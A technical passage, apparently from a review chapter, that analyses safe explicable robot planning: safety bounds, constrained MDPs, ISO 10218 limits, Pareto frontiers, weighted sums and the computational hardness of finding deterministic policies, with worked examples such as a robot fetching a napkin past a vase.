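In the robot's model, reaching straight past the vase always knocks it over. Most other actions succeed 90 per cent of the time. Putting the napkin anywhere on the table has a reward of 10, knocking over the vase has a reward of −10, and either outcome ends the task. In the user's model, only putting the napkin close to her has a reward of 10, and knocking over the vase has no penalty.

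The optimal policy took two steps and left the napkin next to the vase. With the planner's bound δ set to 0.85, the robot picked up the napkin, drove its base round towards the user so that the vase was no longer in the way, and put the napkin next to her plate. At δ = 0.80, it moved the vase aside before fetching the napkin and putting it next to the plate.

Both behaviours gave the user what she expected and avoided the reach that would certainly have spilled the water. But according to the appendix, each attempt to move the vase has a 90 per cent chance of success, a 5 per cent chance of tipping it and a 5 per cent chance of leaving it where it was. If the robot keeps trying until the vase moves or tips, the vase tips with probability 0.05/0.95, or 1 in 19. The appendix lists no way for the robot to tip the vase by driving round.

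The paper gives no discount factor for the trial. Without discounting, moving the vase has an average return of (18 × 10 − 10)/19 = 8.95, which is 89 per cent of the best and would also pass at δ = 0.85. The behaviour appeared only at 0.80, presumably because of the discount on the extra step or the order in which the search tried its changes. The size of the spill penalty matters more. The penalty of −10 cancels the reward for delivering one napkin, but with a penalty of −100, moving the vase would have kept only 42 per cent of the best return and failed at either bound.

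Any policy that passes at 0.85 also passes at 0.80, so the robot could still have driven round the vase. But the objective doesn't include a feasible policy's return in the robot's model, and the user's model has no penalty for a spill, so nothing in the objective favoured the less risky behaviour. The designer could change this by breaking ties in favour of the policy with the higher return in the robot's model.

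Hanni and colleagues write in their introduction that the bound ensures the robot "never chooses an unsafe behavior". This is true by their definition, because they use safe to mean feasible. But a policy with a 1 in 19 chance of tipping a vase of water next to someone's dinner is not safe in the ordinary sense, or at least the designer should have to state explicitly that it is. They are more careful in a footnote, where they assume that safety goes down as cost in the robot's model goes up, and in the appendix, where they call it an intuition that unsafe behaviour would have a low return. They leave other definitions of safety, including worst-case ones, to future work.

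The trial shows that the planner can run on a real robot and that changing δ changes what the robot does. The paper doesn't report the number of repeated runs or spills, so we can't tell how often the vase fell.

### Limiting harm separately

The obvious alternative is to stop putting harm and task performance into one number. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of doing so. The most popular is the constrained MDP, in which the designer defines a cost c for each step and requires

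E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

for some limit d. In their survey, costs cannot be negative. A robot therefore can't make up for a spill by collecting more reward, as it can under the safety bound. If a fallen vase costs 1 and everything else costs 0, moving the vase has an expected cost of 1/19, or about 0.05, however much the napkin is worth. A limit of 0.01 rules it out.

Hanni and colleagues note that separate costs would fit easily into safe explicable planning if the two models differed only in their rewards. When the models also differ in their transition probabilities or discount factors, the usual linear-programming solution no longer works, because it relies on counting how often a policy visits each state, and that count differs between the models.

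One advantage of the safety bound over the standard constrained MDP is that it covers every state. The survey's cost limit applies to an average over the robot's possible starting states, so a policy can be dangerous from an unusual start and still meet the limit. However, a designer could also apply a cost limit to every state.

An average also doesn't show how harm is spread across trips. A robot that averages 0.1 collisions per trip might have one collision on every tenth trip, or ten collisions on one trip in a hundred. To control the chance of any harm at all, the designer can require that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state stays below a threshold. This probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cap on that number also caps the probability, sometimes far more tightly than necessary. In the dining-table trial, the probability and the expected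 number are equal because a spill ends the task and so can happen only once.

Wachi and colleagues describe the probability limit as hard to solve directly, and most work they cite uses approximations. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) later extended a learning method to handle it in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, if the robot starts with a safe policy, training keeps any violation of the limit small with high probability. The size of the violation depends on the bias in the method's estimates and the number of practice runs used for each update. They trained a humanoid robot to make whole-body movements and a small drone to fly between waypoints without collisions, then moved both policies from simulation to hardware without further training. They acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the proof. The paper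 uses δ for the tolerated probability of harm, so a larger δ there means a looser limit, the reverse of its meaning in safe explicable planning.

### Worst cases and hard prohibitions

A robot that judges policies by expected return can treat a small chance of disaster as interchangeable with a certain small loss. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* calls this risk neutrality and places it at one end of a range, with judging each policy by its worst possible outcome at the other. The paper looks for sensible measures in between, which give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else.

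One such measure is the average return over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. In the handover example, C's expected return is 11.6, close to B's 12.5. But in 2 per cent of handovers at C, the arm tips the cup and the return is about −165. C's average over the worst 5 per cent is therefore about −57, while B's is still 12.5.

Planning for the worst case is rarely practical around people, because it means allowing for absurd behaviour. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, point out that a robot car would have to keep a very large distance from a driver who might be trying to hit it. They assume that people will take some reasonable evasive action when they need to, such as braking. Before each move, their program checks whether the robot and the person could still come to a safe stop if both began to brake. If they could not, the robot brakes at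 once. They tested this only in simulation, with simulated drivers and with real people using a keyboard.

Their guarantee also holds only if the human driver allows for the possibility that the robot will brake. Their safety argument therefore depends partly on what people expect, unlike the one in safe explicable planning.

Other planners forbid risky actions outright. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, extended a planner that they tried on a mobile robot carrying workpieces around a demonstration factory. For each action, the designer lists the intended effect and any other effects that might realistically occur. The planner bans every action with a listed effect that leads to an unsafe state, however unlikely that effect is. The designer therefore doesn't need to estimate the probabilities of rare failures, which is hard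 to do. If accurate probabilities are available, Vermaelen and Holvoet recommend an MDP instead.

At the dining table, this planner would ban both reaching past the vase and moving it, but would leave the robot free to drive round. A ban is also the natural way to write a rule such as a full halt at every stop sign. But bans are brittle. If somebody adds to the list that the base might bump the table, driving round is banned too. In one of the paper's examples, a 5 × 5 grid with unsafe squares along the edges, so many squares have no permitted action that the planner finds no complete policy unless the designer rules out those squares in advance. The guarantee also covers only the effects that somebody listed.

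A designer could combine these criteria by banning the reach past the vase, capping the probability of any other spill at 1 per cent, and using δ only to limit the time and energy the robot spends on doing what people expect, which δ measures well.

### What ISO 10218 asks of industrial robots

In February 2025, ISO published a major revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation. In the published outline of Part 1, ISO (2025) lists risk assessment, emergency and protective stops, speed-limit monitoring, stopping-distance limits, and verification. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates rules from a separate document for robots that share a workspace with people.

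Many of these requirements are physical quantities. Part 1 now puts robots into two classes, as Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots*. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm per second, and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons, which is below the onset of pain for every body part in the study on which the figure is based. The robot must be unable to exceed these limits, even without its safety functions. All other robots are in Class II and need more reliable safety functions. One way to meet this requirement is to keep the rate of dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation. This rate covers failures of protective functions such as an emergency stop, not injuries.

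For robots that may touch people, Part 2 sets limits on force and pressure. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, it distinguishes between contact that traps part of the body and contact that pushes it away. These limits do not loosen when the robot's task is more valuable. An inspector would therefore learn very little from a planner's δ about whether a robot complied, although a designer could use safe explicable planning to choose among behaviours that already comply.

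The MOVO in the dining-table trial would fall outside the standard anyway. Part 1 is for workplaces that exclude the public, and Part 2 excludes service robots and household products from its scope (ISO, 2025). The nearest equivalent is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, including mobile servants (ISO, 2014). A revision covering service robots in general is at the final-draft stage. Even with limits on force and speed, the planner would still have to protect the vase, since an arm can easily push one over with less than 50 newtons.

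## What the Pareto formulation says about the trade-off

When a designer lowers δ, the robot may give up more of its own return to do what people expect. Before choosing δ, the designer would want to know how much closer the behaviour gets to what people expect for each point of return lost. Papers on safe explicable planning describe this trade-off using Pareto optimality, a standard way to compare options on several measures. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it.

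The policies that pass this test depend on the measures, and the papers have used two different sets. *Safe Explicable Robot Planning* (2023), the preprint that became the 2024 paper, places the solution on the Pareto frontier of a multi-objective problem. The natural reading is that each policy has two scores, its return in the robot's model and its return in the human's model. A policy is then on the frontier if no other policy does better in one model without doing worse in the other.

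In the 2024 paper, Hanni and colleagues instead discard every policy that breaks the safety bound, then compare the rest state by state, using only their returns in the human's model. A remaining policy belongs to the Pareto set over states if no other remaining policy does at least as well from every state and better from at least one.

If the planner returns three policies, all three meet the same safety bound, and the planner doesn't compare their returns in the robot's model beyond checking that they meet it. Because of the name "Pareto", a designer might mistake them for a cautious policy, one that closely matches what people expect, and a compromise between the two. To find out how much return the robot gives up by behaving as people expect, the designer has to change δ and run the planner again.

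### The price of expected behaviour

Suppose a robot always starts in the same state and has five policies to choose from.

| Policy | Return in the robot's model | Return in the human's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 100 | 20 |
| P2 | 92 | 40 |
| P3 | 85 | 80 |
| P4 | 80 | 70 |
| P5 | 30 | 100 |

P1 is optimal in the robot's model. P5 is the behaviour the observer expects most, but it is unsafe. P3 dominates P4, so there is no reason to use P4. The other four policies form the Pareto frontier of the two returns.

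For any given δ, the planner picks the feasible policy with the highest return in the human's model. As the designer loosens the bound, the choice moves along the frontier:

| Bound δ | Policy chosen | Robot's return lost since the last step | Human's return gained | Loss per point gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.92 | P1 | – | – | – |
| Above 0.85, up to 0.92 | P2 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |
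| Above 0.30, up to 0.85 | P3 | 7 | 40 | 0.18 |
| Up to 0.30 | P5 | 55 | 20 | 2.75 |

A designer who tries only δ = 0.90 gets P2 and can't see from that result that δ = 0.85 would double the explicability score for another 7 points. Loosening the bound further changes nothing until it reaches 0.30, where the robot switches to the unsafe policy and gives up almost sixteen times as much for each point of explicability as in the step before. The last column is a rough guide, because 20 points in the human's model may matter more to her at one end of the scale than at the other.

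The designer can also miss policies by changing δ in steps that are too large. Steps of 0.2 go from P1 straight to P3. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, raise this objection to methods that limit one objective and optimise the other. In the example, the designer can easily avoid the problem by starting without a bound, which gives P5, with a robot's return of 30. They then repeatedly ask for the most expected policy with a higher return than the last one. Requiring a return above 30 gives P3, above 85 gives P2, and above 92 gives P1. When the bound covers many states, the number to exceed each time is the smallest fraction of the best return that the last policy kept in any state.

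The published experiments provide little evidence of how large this trade-off is. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) found the expected trend, with plan cost rising as the robot moved from its optimal plan towards the one people expected. Hanni and colleagues ran their planner at several bounds but mostly report the resulting behaviour rather than both returns. In the dining-table trial, the napkin ended up next to the plate at both bounds, so loosening the bound seems to have increased the return in the user's model little, if at all.

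### What a weighted sum leaves out

Earlier explicable planners combined the two measures into a weighted sum. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that explicable planning has several objectives and adds them together to keep the formulation simple. Such a planner would choose whichever of the five policies has the highest R + λH, where R is the return in the robot's model and H the return in the human's model.

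It picks P1 if λ is below 0.25, P3 if λ is between 0.25 and 2.75, and P5 if λ is above 2.75. It never picks P2, because P2 scores higher than P1 only if λ is above 0.4 and higher than P3 only if λ is below 0.175, and no λ meets both conditions.

If we plot each policy with R on one axis and H on the other, a straight line from P1 to P3 passes through H = 52 at R = 92. P2 has the same R but an H of only 40, so it lies well below the line. A weighted sum misses P2 because it can only find policies on the outer edge of the plot. A frontier that dips inward like this is called non-convex.

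Robot planning produces these dents easily. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pass two obstacles while keeping its path short and its distance from them large. The weighted sum finds only a small share of the Pareto-optimal routes, and trying more weights does not help because no weight selects the missing ones. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) shows how to choose weights so that the solutions spread evenly along the frontier. This saves effort, but it also cannot find the solutions in a dent.

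If a designer values the two returns at a fixed rate of exchange, the weighted sum is right to skip P2. Moving from P1 to P2 gives up 0.40 points of the robot's return for each point of explicability gained, while moving from P2 to P3 gives up only 0.18. A designer who accepts the first rate should also accept the second and go on to P3.

But people often don't have a fixed rate. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mine owner with three sites. One has only the first of two minerals, another has only the second, and the third has some of each but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two clients, even though there may be no weighted sum of the two minerals that selects it. A safety limit is another preference without a fixed rate. If the robot can lose at most 10 points, P2 is the best policy, and the designer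 needs a bound to find it.

The two methods also respond differently when the designer sets the number slightly wrong. Raising λ from 2.7 to 2.8 moves the robot from P3 to P5 and cuts its return from 85 to 30. Lowering δ from 0.86 to 0.85 moves it from P2 to P3, but its return falls only from 92 to 85. The return can also drop sharply under a bound, as it does when δ reaches 0.30, but the bound keeps it from falling below the fraction the designer has set, whereas a weight guarantees no minimum.

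Some other ways of combining objectives can select P2. Wilde and colleagues recommend a weighted maximum, which judges each option by its worst weighted score. Applied here, the method calculates how far each policy falls short of 100 in each model, multiplies the shortfall in the robot's model by a weight w, and chooses the policy whose larger shortfall is smallest. With w = 5, the larger shortfall is 80 for P1, 60 for P2 and 75 for P3, so the method chooses P2. It does so for any w between 4 and 10.

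This method can find every policy on the frontier, but Wilde and colleagues prove that it makes finding a path on a graph NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) reports a faster method that cuts computing time by a factor of 10 to 100. The weight is still hard to interpret, because a designer who sets w = 5 does not know how much return the robot will lose until the planner has finished, whereas setting δ = 0.90 fixes the limit in advance.

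### Ties

Even with the bound, a planner can choose a dominated policy. If we add a sixth policy, P6, to the example, with returns of 90 in the robot's model and 40 in the human's, then P2 and P6 are both feasible at δ = 0.90 and equally explicable. A planner that ranks feasible policies only by the human's model may choose either. But P2 dominates P6, because its return is 2 points higher in the robot's model and the same in the human's.

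P6 is weakly Pareto-optimal: no policy beats it in both models, but one beats it in the robot's model and ties in the other. (Usage varies here. Hanni and colleagues say that one policy "strictly dominates" another even if it is better on only one measure, while other writers reserve the phrase for being better on all of them.)

The planner can avoid this by breaking ties in favour of the higher return in the robot's model. In a simple list like this one, the chosen policy is then certain to be on the frontier of the two returns. Any policy that dominated it would have at least as high a return in the robot's model, and so would also be feasible. That policy would be either more explicable, or equally explicable with a higher return in the robot's model, so the planner would have chosen it instead. Wilde and colleagues do something similar for the weighted maximum by adding a small multiple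 of the sum of all the objectives.

The argument is weaker when the bound applies to every state. An observer might believe the robot can slip into a corner when in fact it never does. A policy that does what she would like in that corner scores higher in her model and performs just as well from the robot's usual starting point. But the planner still discards it if it would break the bound when started from the corner. The chosen policy is then on the frontier only among feasible policies. The preprint's claim about the frontier needs that qualification, along with the rule for ties.

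### Why several policies survive at one bound

In an ordinary MDP, at least one policy is best from every state, because choosing a better action in a later state never makes the outcome from an earlier one worse. The safety bound creates a trade-off between the choices in different states, because all the losses along the way count towards the same limit.

In an example task, state 1 leads to state 2, which leads to a reward of 100, with no discounting. In each state, the robot can go straight on or make a detour that the human observer expects. A detour lowers the robot's return by 6 points in either state. In the human's model, a detour raises the return by 15 points in state 1 and by 10 in state 2.

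| Policy | Robot's model, from state 1 | Robot's model, from state 2 | Human's model, from state 1 | Human's model, from state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Detour in state 1 | 94 | 100 | 115 | 100 |
| Detour in state 2 | 94 | 94 | 110 | 110 |
| Both detours | 88 | 94 | 125 | 110 |

With δ = 0.9, the robot must keep a return of at least 90 from each state. The planner rules out making both detours because the return from state 1 would be only 88. Either detour alone is feasible. The detour in state 1 is more expected if the robot starts in state 1 (115 against 110), and the detour in state 2 is more expected if it starts in state 2 (110 against 100). Neither dominates the other, so the Pareto set over states contains both single-detour policies.

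These two policies are equally safe when the robot starts in state 1, because both have a return of 94 in the robot's model. They differ in where the robot gives up the return it is allowed to lose. The designer can reduce the set to one policy by either loosening or tightening δ. If they loosen it to 0.88, the robot can make both detours, and that policy dominates all the others. If they tighten it to 0.95, only the policy with no detour is left.

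The set also shrinks if the robot always starts from the same place, leaving only the best feasible policy from that start and any that tie with it. If the robot always starts in state 1, for example, only the returns from state 1 matter to the objective, so the detour in state 1 is the best choice. If the start varies, the designer can average the returns over the possible starts. The detour in state 1 is then the better choice whenever the robot starts there more than two-thirds of the time.

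*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* warns that the set of policies worth keeping can depend on where the task starts, so a problem should specify the start accurately. Hanni and colleagues deliberately leave the start unspecified because their robot may have to act from any state. That is a good reason to apply the safety bound in every state, but less clearly a reason to compare explicability in every state, since an observer may never see the robot start from most of them.

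The number of policies in the set varied a great deal in their simulations:

| Bound δ | Small cliff world | Large cliff world | Cave with the wumpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.97 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 197 |
| 0.85 | 3 | – | – |

In the large cliff world and the cave, the planner grouped similar states and used the same action throughout each group, so the Pareto sets for these two domains include only policies of that kind. At δ = 1, the robot can use any combination of optimal actions, so the choices no longer compete and a single policy is best, apart from ties. Loosening the bound can shrink the set, because a newly feasible policy can dominate policies previously in it. In the large cliff world, the set fell from three policies to two when δ went from 0.95 to 0.93.

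The paper gives the returns of all three policies in the small cliff world at δ = 0.90. From the corner where the robot begins, they score 37.1, 28.8 and 13.6 in the human's model. A designer who cared only about that starting point would choose the policy that scores 37.1. But from another square, the policy with the worst score at the start gets 65.8, while the others get 64.0 and 63.9. Dominance doesn't depend on the size of a difference, so a lead of less than 2 points there is enough to keep this policy in the set, even though it trails by more than 23 points at the start.

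The three policies also show that the bound still had an effect. If the policy the observer expects most were feasible, it would do at least as well as all the others from every square, and any policy with lower returns would drop out of the set. The most expected policy must therefore break the bound from some square, even though the longest harmless detour keeps about 95 per cent of the best return from the starting square.

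### Choosing between policies at random

A robot can achieve combinations of average returns that no single policy offers by choosing between policies at random before each task. In the five-policy example, if it chooses P1 with probability 1/3 and P3 with probability 2/3, its average return is (100 + 2 × 85)/3 = 90 in the robot's model and (20 + 2 × 80)/3 = 60 in the human's. On average, this just meets a bound of 0.90, and its explicability score of 60 is well above P2's 40. If it instead chooses P3 with probability 8/15 and P1 otherwise, its average returns are 92 in the robot's model and 52 in the human's, which dominates P2.

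This is why much of the general theory uses randomised policies. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) allows them throughout because deterministic policies may not produce every combination on the frontier. If the robot can choose between policies at random, the dent at P2 disappears. A weighted sum finds P1 and P3, and the designer can mix the two to reach any point on the line between them.

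But P3 alone keeps only 85 per cent of the best return, so two times in three the robot follows a policy that the designer has ruled out. If the lost 15 per cent reflects a higher chance of spilling water on somebody, a person at the table when the robot follows P3 is no safer because it follows a better policy on other days. Hanni and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Their bound is also meant to hold at every later step, and a robot that had just randomly selected P3 would violate it.

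The average explicability score of 60 is just as misleading for someone who watches a single task, because she sees the robot score either 20 or 80. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) restrict their planner to deterministic strategies because they also care about what a robot does in one deployment rather than on average over many.

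Random choices can also make behaviour worse in practice. The safest exploration plans in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) came from a constrained MDP, whose solutions usually involve some randomness. These plans sometimes sent the simulated explorer on aimless walks. Replacing each random choice with the safest of the proposed actions fixed this.

Choosing between policies at random is more defensible when the bound limits something that adds up over many tasks. If δ only restricts how much time and electricity the robot spends on being understood, the owner's total depends on the average per task, so a mixture of policies that meets the bound on average does what the owner asked.

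### When the two models disagree about outcomes

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the main results on weighted sums for several MDPs with the same states and actions. If every weight is above zero, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal among the policies considered. Whether every Pareto-optimal policy can be found with some choice of weights depends on where the two models differ.

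It does if the models have the same transition probabilities and discount factor and the robot may randomise. Then the possible combinations of returns form a convex shape with flat sides, and a deterministic policy produces each corner. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for long-run average costs, that mixing as many deterministic policies as there are objectives is enough to reach the best point on the frontier. With two returns, that means at most two policies, like P1 and P3 above.

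The calculation is also easy in this case, because summing the two reward functions with the chosen weight gives one ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve. The motorway example has this form if the passenger and the designers agree on the traffic and differ only about whether to save time or energy.

In the cliff, the cave and the dining-table trial, the observer is wrong about what the robot's actions lead to, so the observer's model and the robot's model have different transition probabilities. The two returns are then averages over different futures, and the planner cannot merge the models into one MDP. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with two equally weighted models. The weighted sum therefore loses its main advantage, which was turning a hard problem into a familiar one. A bound does not make the problem easy either, but the designer no longer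 gives up an efficient method by using one.

When transition probabilities differ between the two models, remembering what it has already tried can also help the robot. One of Grand-Clément's examples works like a door that opens with a push in the robot's model and with a pull in the human's. Opening it earns 1 point in the robot's model and 4 in the human's, and each failed attempt halves the points still available.

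| Policy | Return in the robot's model | Return in the human's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always push | 1 | 0 |
| Always pull | 0 | 4 |
| Push, then pull if the door is still shut | 1 | 2 |
| Pull, then push if the door is still shut | 0.5 | 4 |

The last two policies dominate the first two. A robot that chooses its actions from the current state alone cannot follow either of them, because the door is shut both before and after a failed attempt. The robot could randomise each time it faces the shut door, but Grand-Clément shows that it would still fall short of the frontier for policies with memory. Since Hanni and colleagues consider only policies without memory or randomness, their search would return one of the first two, unless the designer included the last attempt in the state.

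The example also shows an oddity in measuring explicability by the return in the human's model. A real robot that always pushes and one that would pull if the push failed behave identically, because the first push opens the door. The observer is equally surprised by both. Yet one policy scores 0 and the other scores 2, because the score counts a pull that the real robot never makes.

Policies without memory can also get this kind of credit for their actions in states that the observer thinks the robot might reach but that it never reaches. Some of the 197 policies in the cave may therefore differ mainly in how they would respond to moves going astray, which never happens in the robot's model. A designer could simulate each policy in that model and group those that look the same before asking anyone to choose between them.

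### Planners that compute the whole frontier

Several recent robot planners show the designer the Pareto frontier, so that they can see how much of one objective they would give up for another before choosing a bound. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) presents one planner that approximates the full frontier and another that minimises one objective while keeping the others under set limits. Both are for robots that move continuously and are limited by their dynamics, such as a car that cannot turn on the spot.

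Their planners build a tree of partial paths. An ordinary planner of this type keeps only the best path it has found to each small region, judged by a single objective such as length. That is a mistake when there is also a limit on something else, such as risk. The shortest path to a doorway may use almost all the allowed risk, while a slightly longer one uses hardly any. A planner that has kept only the shortest path may then find no acceptable way to continue. Razzaq and colleagues therefore keep a set of paths to each region, none of which dominates another. They prove that, with enough running time, the planners come close to the best solutions that leave some clearance from obstacles.

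*PO-RRT* (2026), a thesis on path planning, applies the same idea to path length and the probability of failure. The user can set hard limits on either, see the length and failure probability of each remaining route, and choose one. In safe explicable planning, safety is part of a return that also includes energy, time and success, so even a complete frontier of the two returns would not show how likely the robot is to spill the water.

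Better information can shift a planner's frontier. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a car crossing a four-lane motorway and plotted safety against efficiency for several planners. Compared with simpler planners, the one that inferred how aggressive or timid other drivers were typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. They drew each frontier by solving weighted sums and joining the results with straight lines, so the plots would not show any non-convex regions. The comparison is still useful to a designer about to loosen δ, because a better model of the surroundings may improve both returns at once.

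Watanabe and colleagues come closest to the problem of matching what people want at an acceptable cost. Their robot learns a task from demonstrations and treats the ways people demonstrate most often as the preferred ones. The designer writes the safety rules separately, as statements of what must never happen, and the learning method cannot produce a task description that violates them. The planner then computes every Pareto-optimal combination of robot cost and user preference that a deterministic strategy can achieve. It assumes worst-case behaviour from the environment, so each point on the frontier is a guaranteed result rather than an average one.

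This frontier lets the designer choose among plans by comparing cost with preference while the safety rules stay fixed. But the method measures how people do the task themselves, which may differ from what they expect of a robot. It also uses a single model of how the world responds to the robot's actions. None of these planners handles an observer who is wrong about how the world responds, as the user at the dining table was.

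## Exact search for every Pareto-optimal policy

A planner could find the Pareto set over states by evaluating every deterministic policy and comparing the results, but even a grid of 16 squares with four moves each has 4^16 policies, about 4.3 billion. Hanni and colleagues reduce the work by first dropping actions that no feasible policy can contain, then searching the remaining policies in an order that lets them abandon whole branches at once. They prove that the search finds the entire set, but it could still take an hour and a half on the 16-square grid.

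### Why the usual linear programme fails

An ordinary constrained MDP needs no such search. The standard method looks for a set of numbers x(s, a) instead of a policy. Each is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If μ(s′) is the probability that the robot starts in s′, the numbers must satisfy

Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} T(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a)

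for every state s′. In other words, the robot is in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. The return is the sum of R(s, a) · x(s, a) over all states and actions, and any cost is a similar sum. Everything is linear in x, so a computer can solve large problems quickly. The share of each action in a state's total then gives the policy.

These counts depend on the transition probabilities, which differ between the robot's model and the human's. In the robot's model of the cliff, each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, so a robot that keeps trying to walk along the edge is certain to reach the next square eventually. In the human's model, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7, veers to each side with probability 0.1 and goes nowhere with probability 0.1. The robot therefore reaches the next square directly 78 per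 cent of the time (0.7/0.9) and goes over the cliff 11 per cent of the time.

The same policy thus has one set of counts, x_R, for the safety bound and another, x_H, for explicability. Each set satisfies its own linear equations, but both must describe the same policy:

x_R(s, a) / Σ_b x_R(s, b) = x_H(s, a) / Σ_b x_H(s, b)

This condition multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem nonlinear. Without the condition, the programme could report the explicability of one policy and the safety of another.

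Even when the transitions agree, the linear programme may not return the kind of policy Hanni and colleagues want. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. A single constraint can therefore make the robot choose at random in one state. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, when the discount factors differ, an optimal policy can settle into a fixed rule after some number of steps, but it may randomise and vary from step to step before then.

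### How hard the problem is

Requiring a deterministic policy makes even the one-model problem NP-hard. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves this by showing that the problem includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once.

Suppose a robot earns a point whenever it is in its home town, but may earn no more than it would by coming home every n steps, where n is the number of towns. A deterministic policy picks one road out of each town, so the robot either never comes home or does so at least every n steps. Coming home more often than that exceeds the limit. The robot can reach the limit exactly only by visiting all the other towns before returning, so finding the best policy would also show whether such a trip exists.

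McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, explains why the usual way to solve an MDP, working backwards from the end of the task, fails under a constraint. Whether the robot can take an action depends on how much of the constraint's limit it has already used and how much it would use in other branches of the task. McMahan's algorithm efficiently finds a near-optimal deterministic policy, but only for one model and one constraint. With two constraints, even finding a feasible policy can be NP-hard. Safe explicable planning has a constraint for every state, but the robot's optimal policy is normally a feasible one to start from.

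*Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) is a closer match. It studies a setting where one party chooses the actions and another can leave whenever it expects to lose by continuing. Finding the best deterministic policy is again NP-hard, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit.

Safe explicable planning also includes the knapsack problem. We can extend the two-detour example to a long row of states, each with its own detour. Every detour adds some explicability and uses up some of the return the robot is allowed to lose. Finding the most explicable feasible policy from the first state means choosing the detours that together add the most explicability without exceeding the allowed loss. This is hard even though every action leads to the same place in both models.

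The Pareto set can also be very large. Suppose the row has 20 states, all detours cost the robot the same, and the bound allows ten of them. Suppose too that each detour adds more explicability than all the later ones together. Then every choice of ten detours belongs to the Pareto set, which makes 184,756 policies. No other feasible policy dominates any of these, because each one scores higher than the other policy when the robot starts at the last state where only the first of the two takes a detour. The other policy's extra detours after that state cannot make up for the missing one. Any algorithm that lists the whole set must therefore list all 184,756 policies.

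Sets like this also arise outside explicability. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) studies agents whose limited resources restrict what they can do, and finds that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts.

Different transition probabilities also make the problem harder, as Grand-Clément's result on weighted sums showed. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) considers the average reward of one policy across several MDPs. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given average is NP-complete even for three-step tasks, and guaranteeing more than seven-eighths of the best average is NP-hard. That proof uses many MDPs, but *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves hardness with only two sets of transition probabilities when the designer judges each policy by its worst case, even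 if the robot may randomise.

### What memory would change

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a requirement very similar to the safety bound. They require the expected future cost to stay within a state-dependent limit after every sequence of events the robot can reach. If the robot's and the human's models differed only in their rewards, the safety bound would fit this form, with the negative of the robot's reward as the cost and −δV*(s) as the limit.

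They prove that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard for policies without memory. The problem becomes tractable if the robot may remember what has happened. For each state, their algorithm computes which combinations of future reward and future cost are still achievable. The robot then keeps a target combination and updates it after every step, so it doesn't need to store an action for every possible history.

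In the two-detour example, a robot with memory can skip the detour in state 2 if it has already made the one in state 1, and make it otherwise. This policy scores 115 in the human's model from state 1 and 110 from state 2, the best feasible score in each case. It dominates both single-detour policies, so the designer no longer has to choose between them.

The algorithm's drawbacks are that it may return a randomised policy and can exceed each limit by a small tolerance. Gan and Mandal also assume a single set of transition probabilities. Their method calculates reward and cost separately, so it might extend to two sets, but that would need its own proof.

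### Dropping actions that always break the bound

Let Q*(s, a) be the robot's return if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Hanni and colleagues drop a in state s if

Q*(s, a) < δ · V*(s)

In the handover example, once the robot is holding the box, putting it down at B gives a return of 15 in the robot's model, compared with 14 at C and 10 at A. At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 13.5, so the planner drops A and keeps C.

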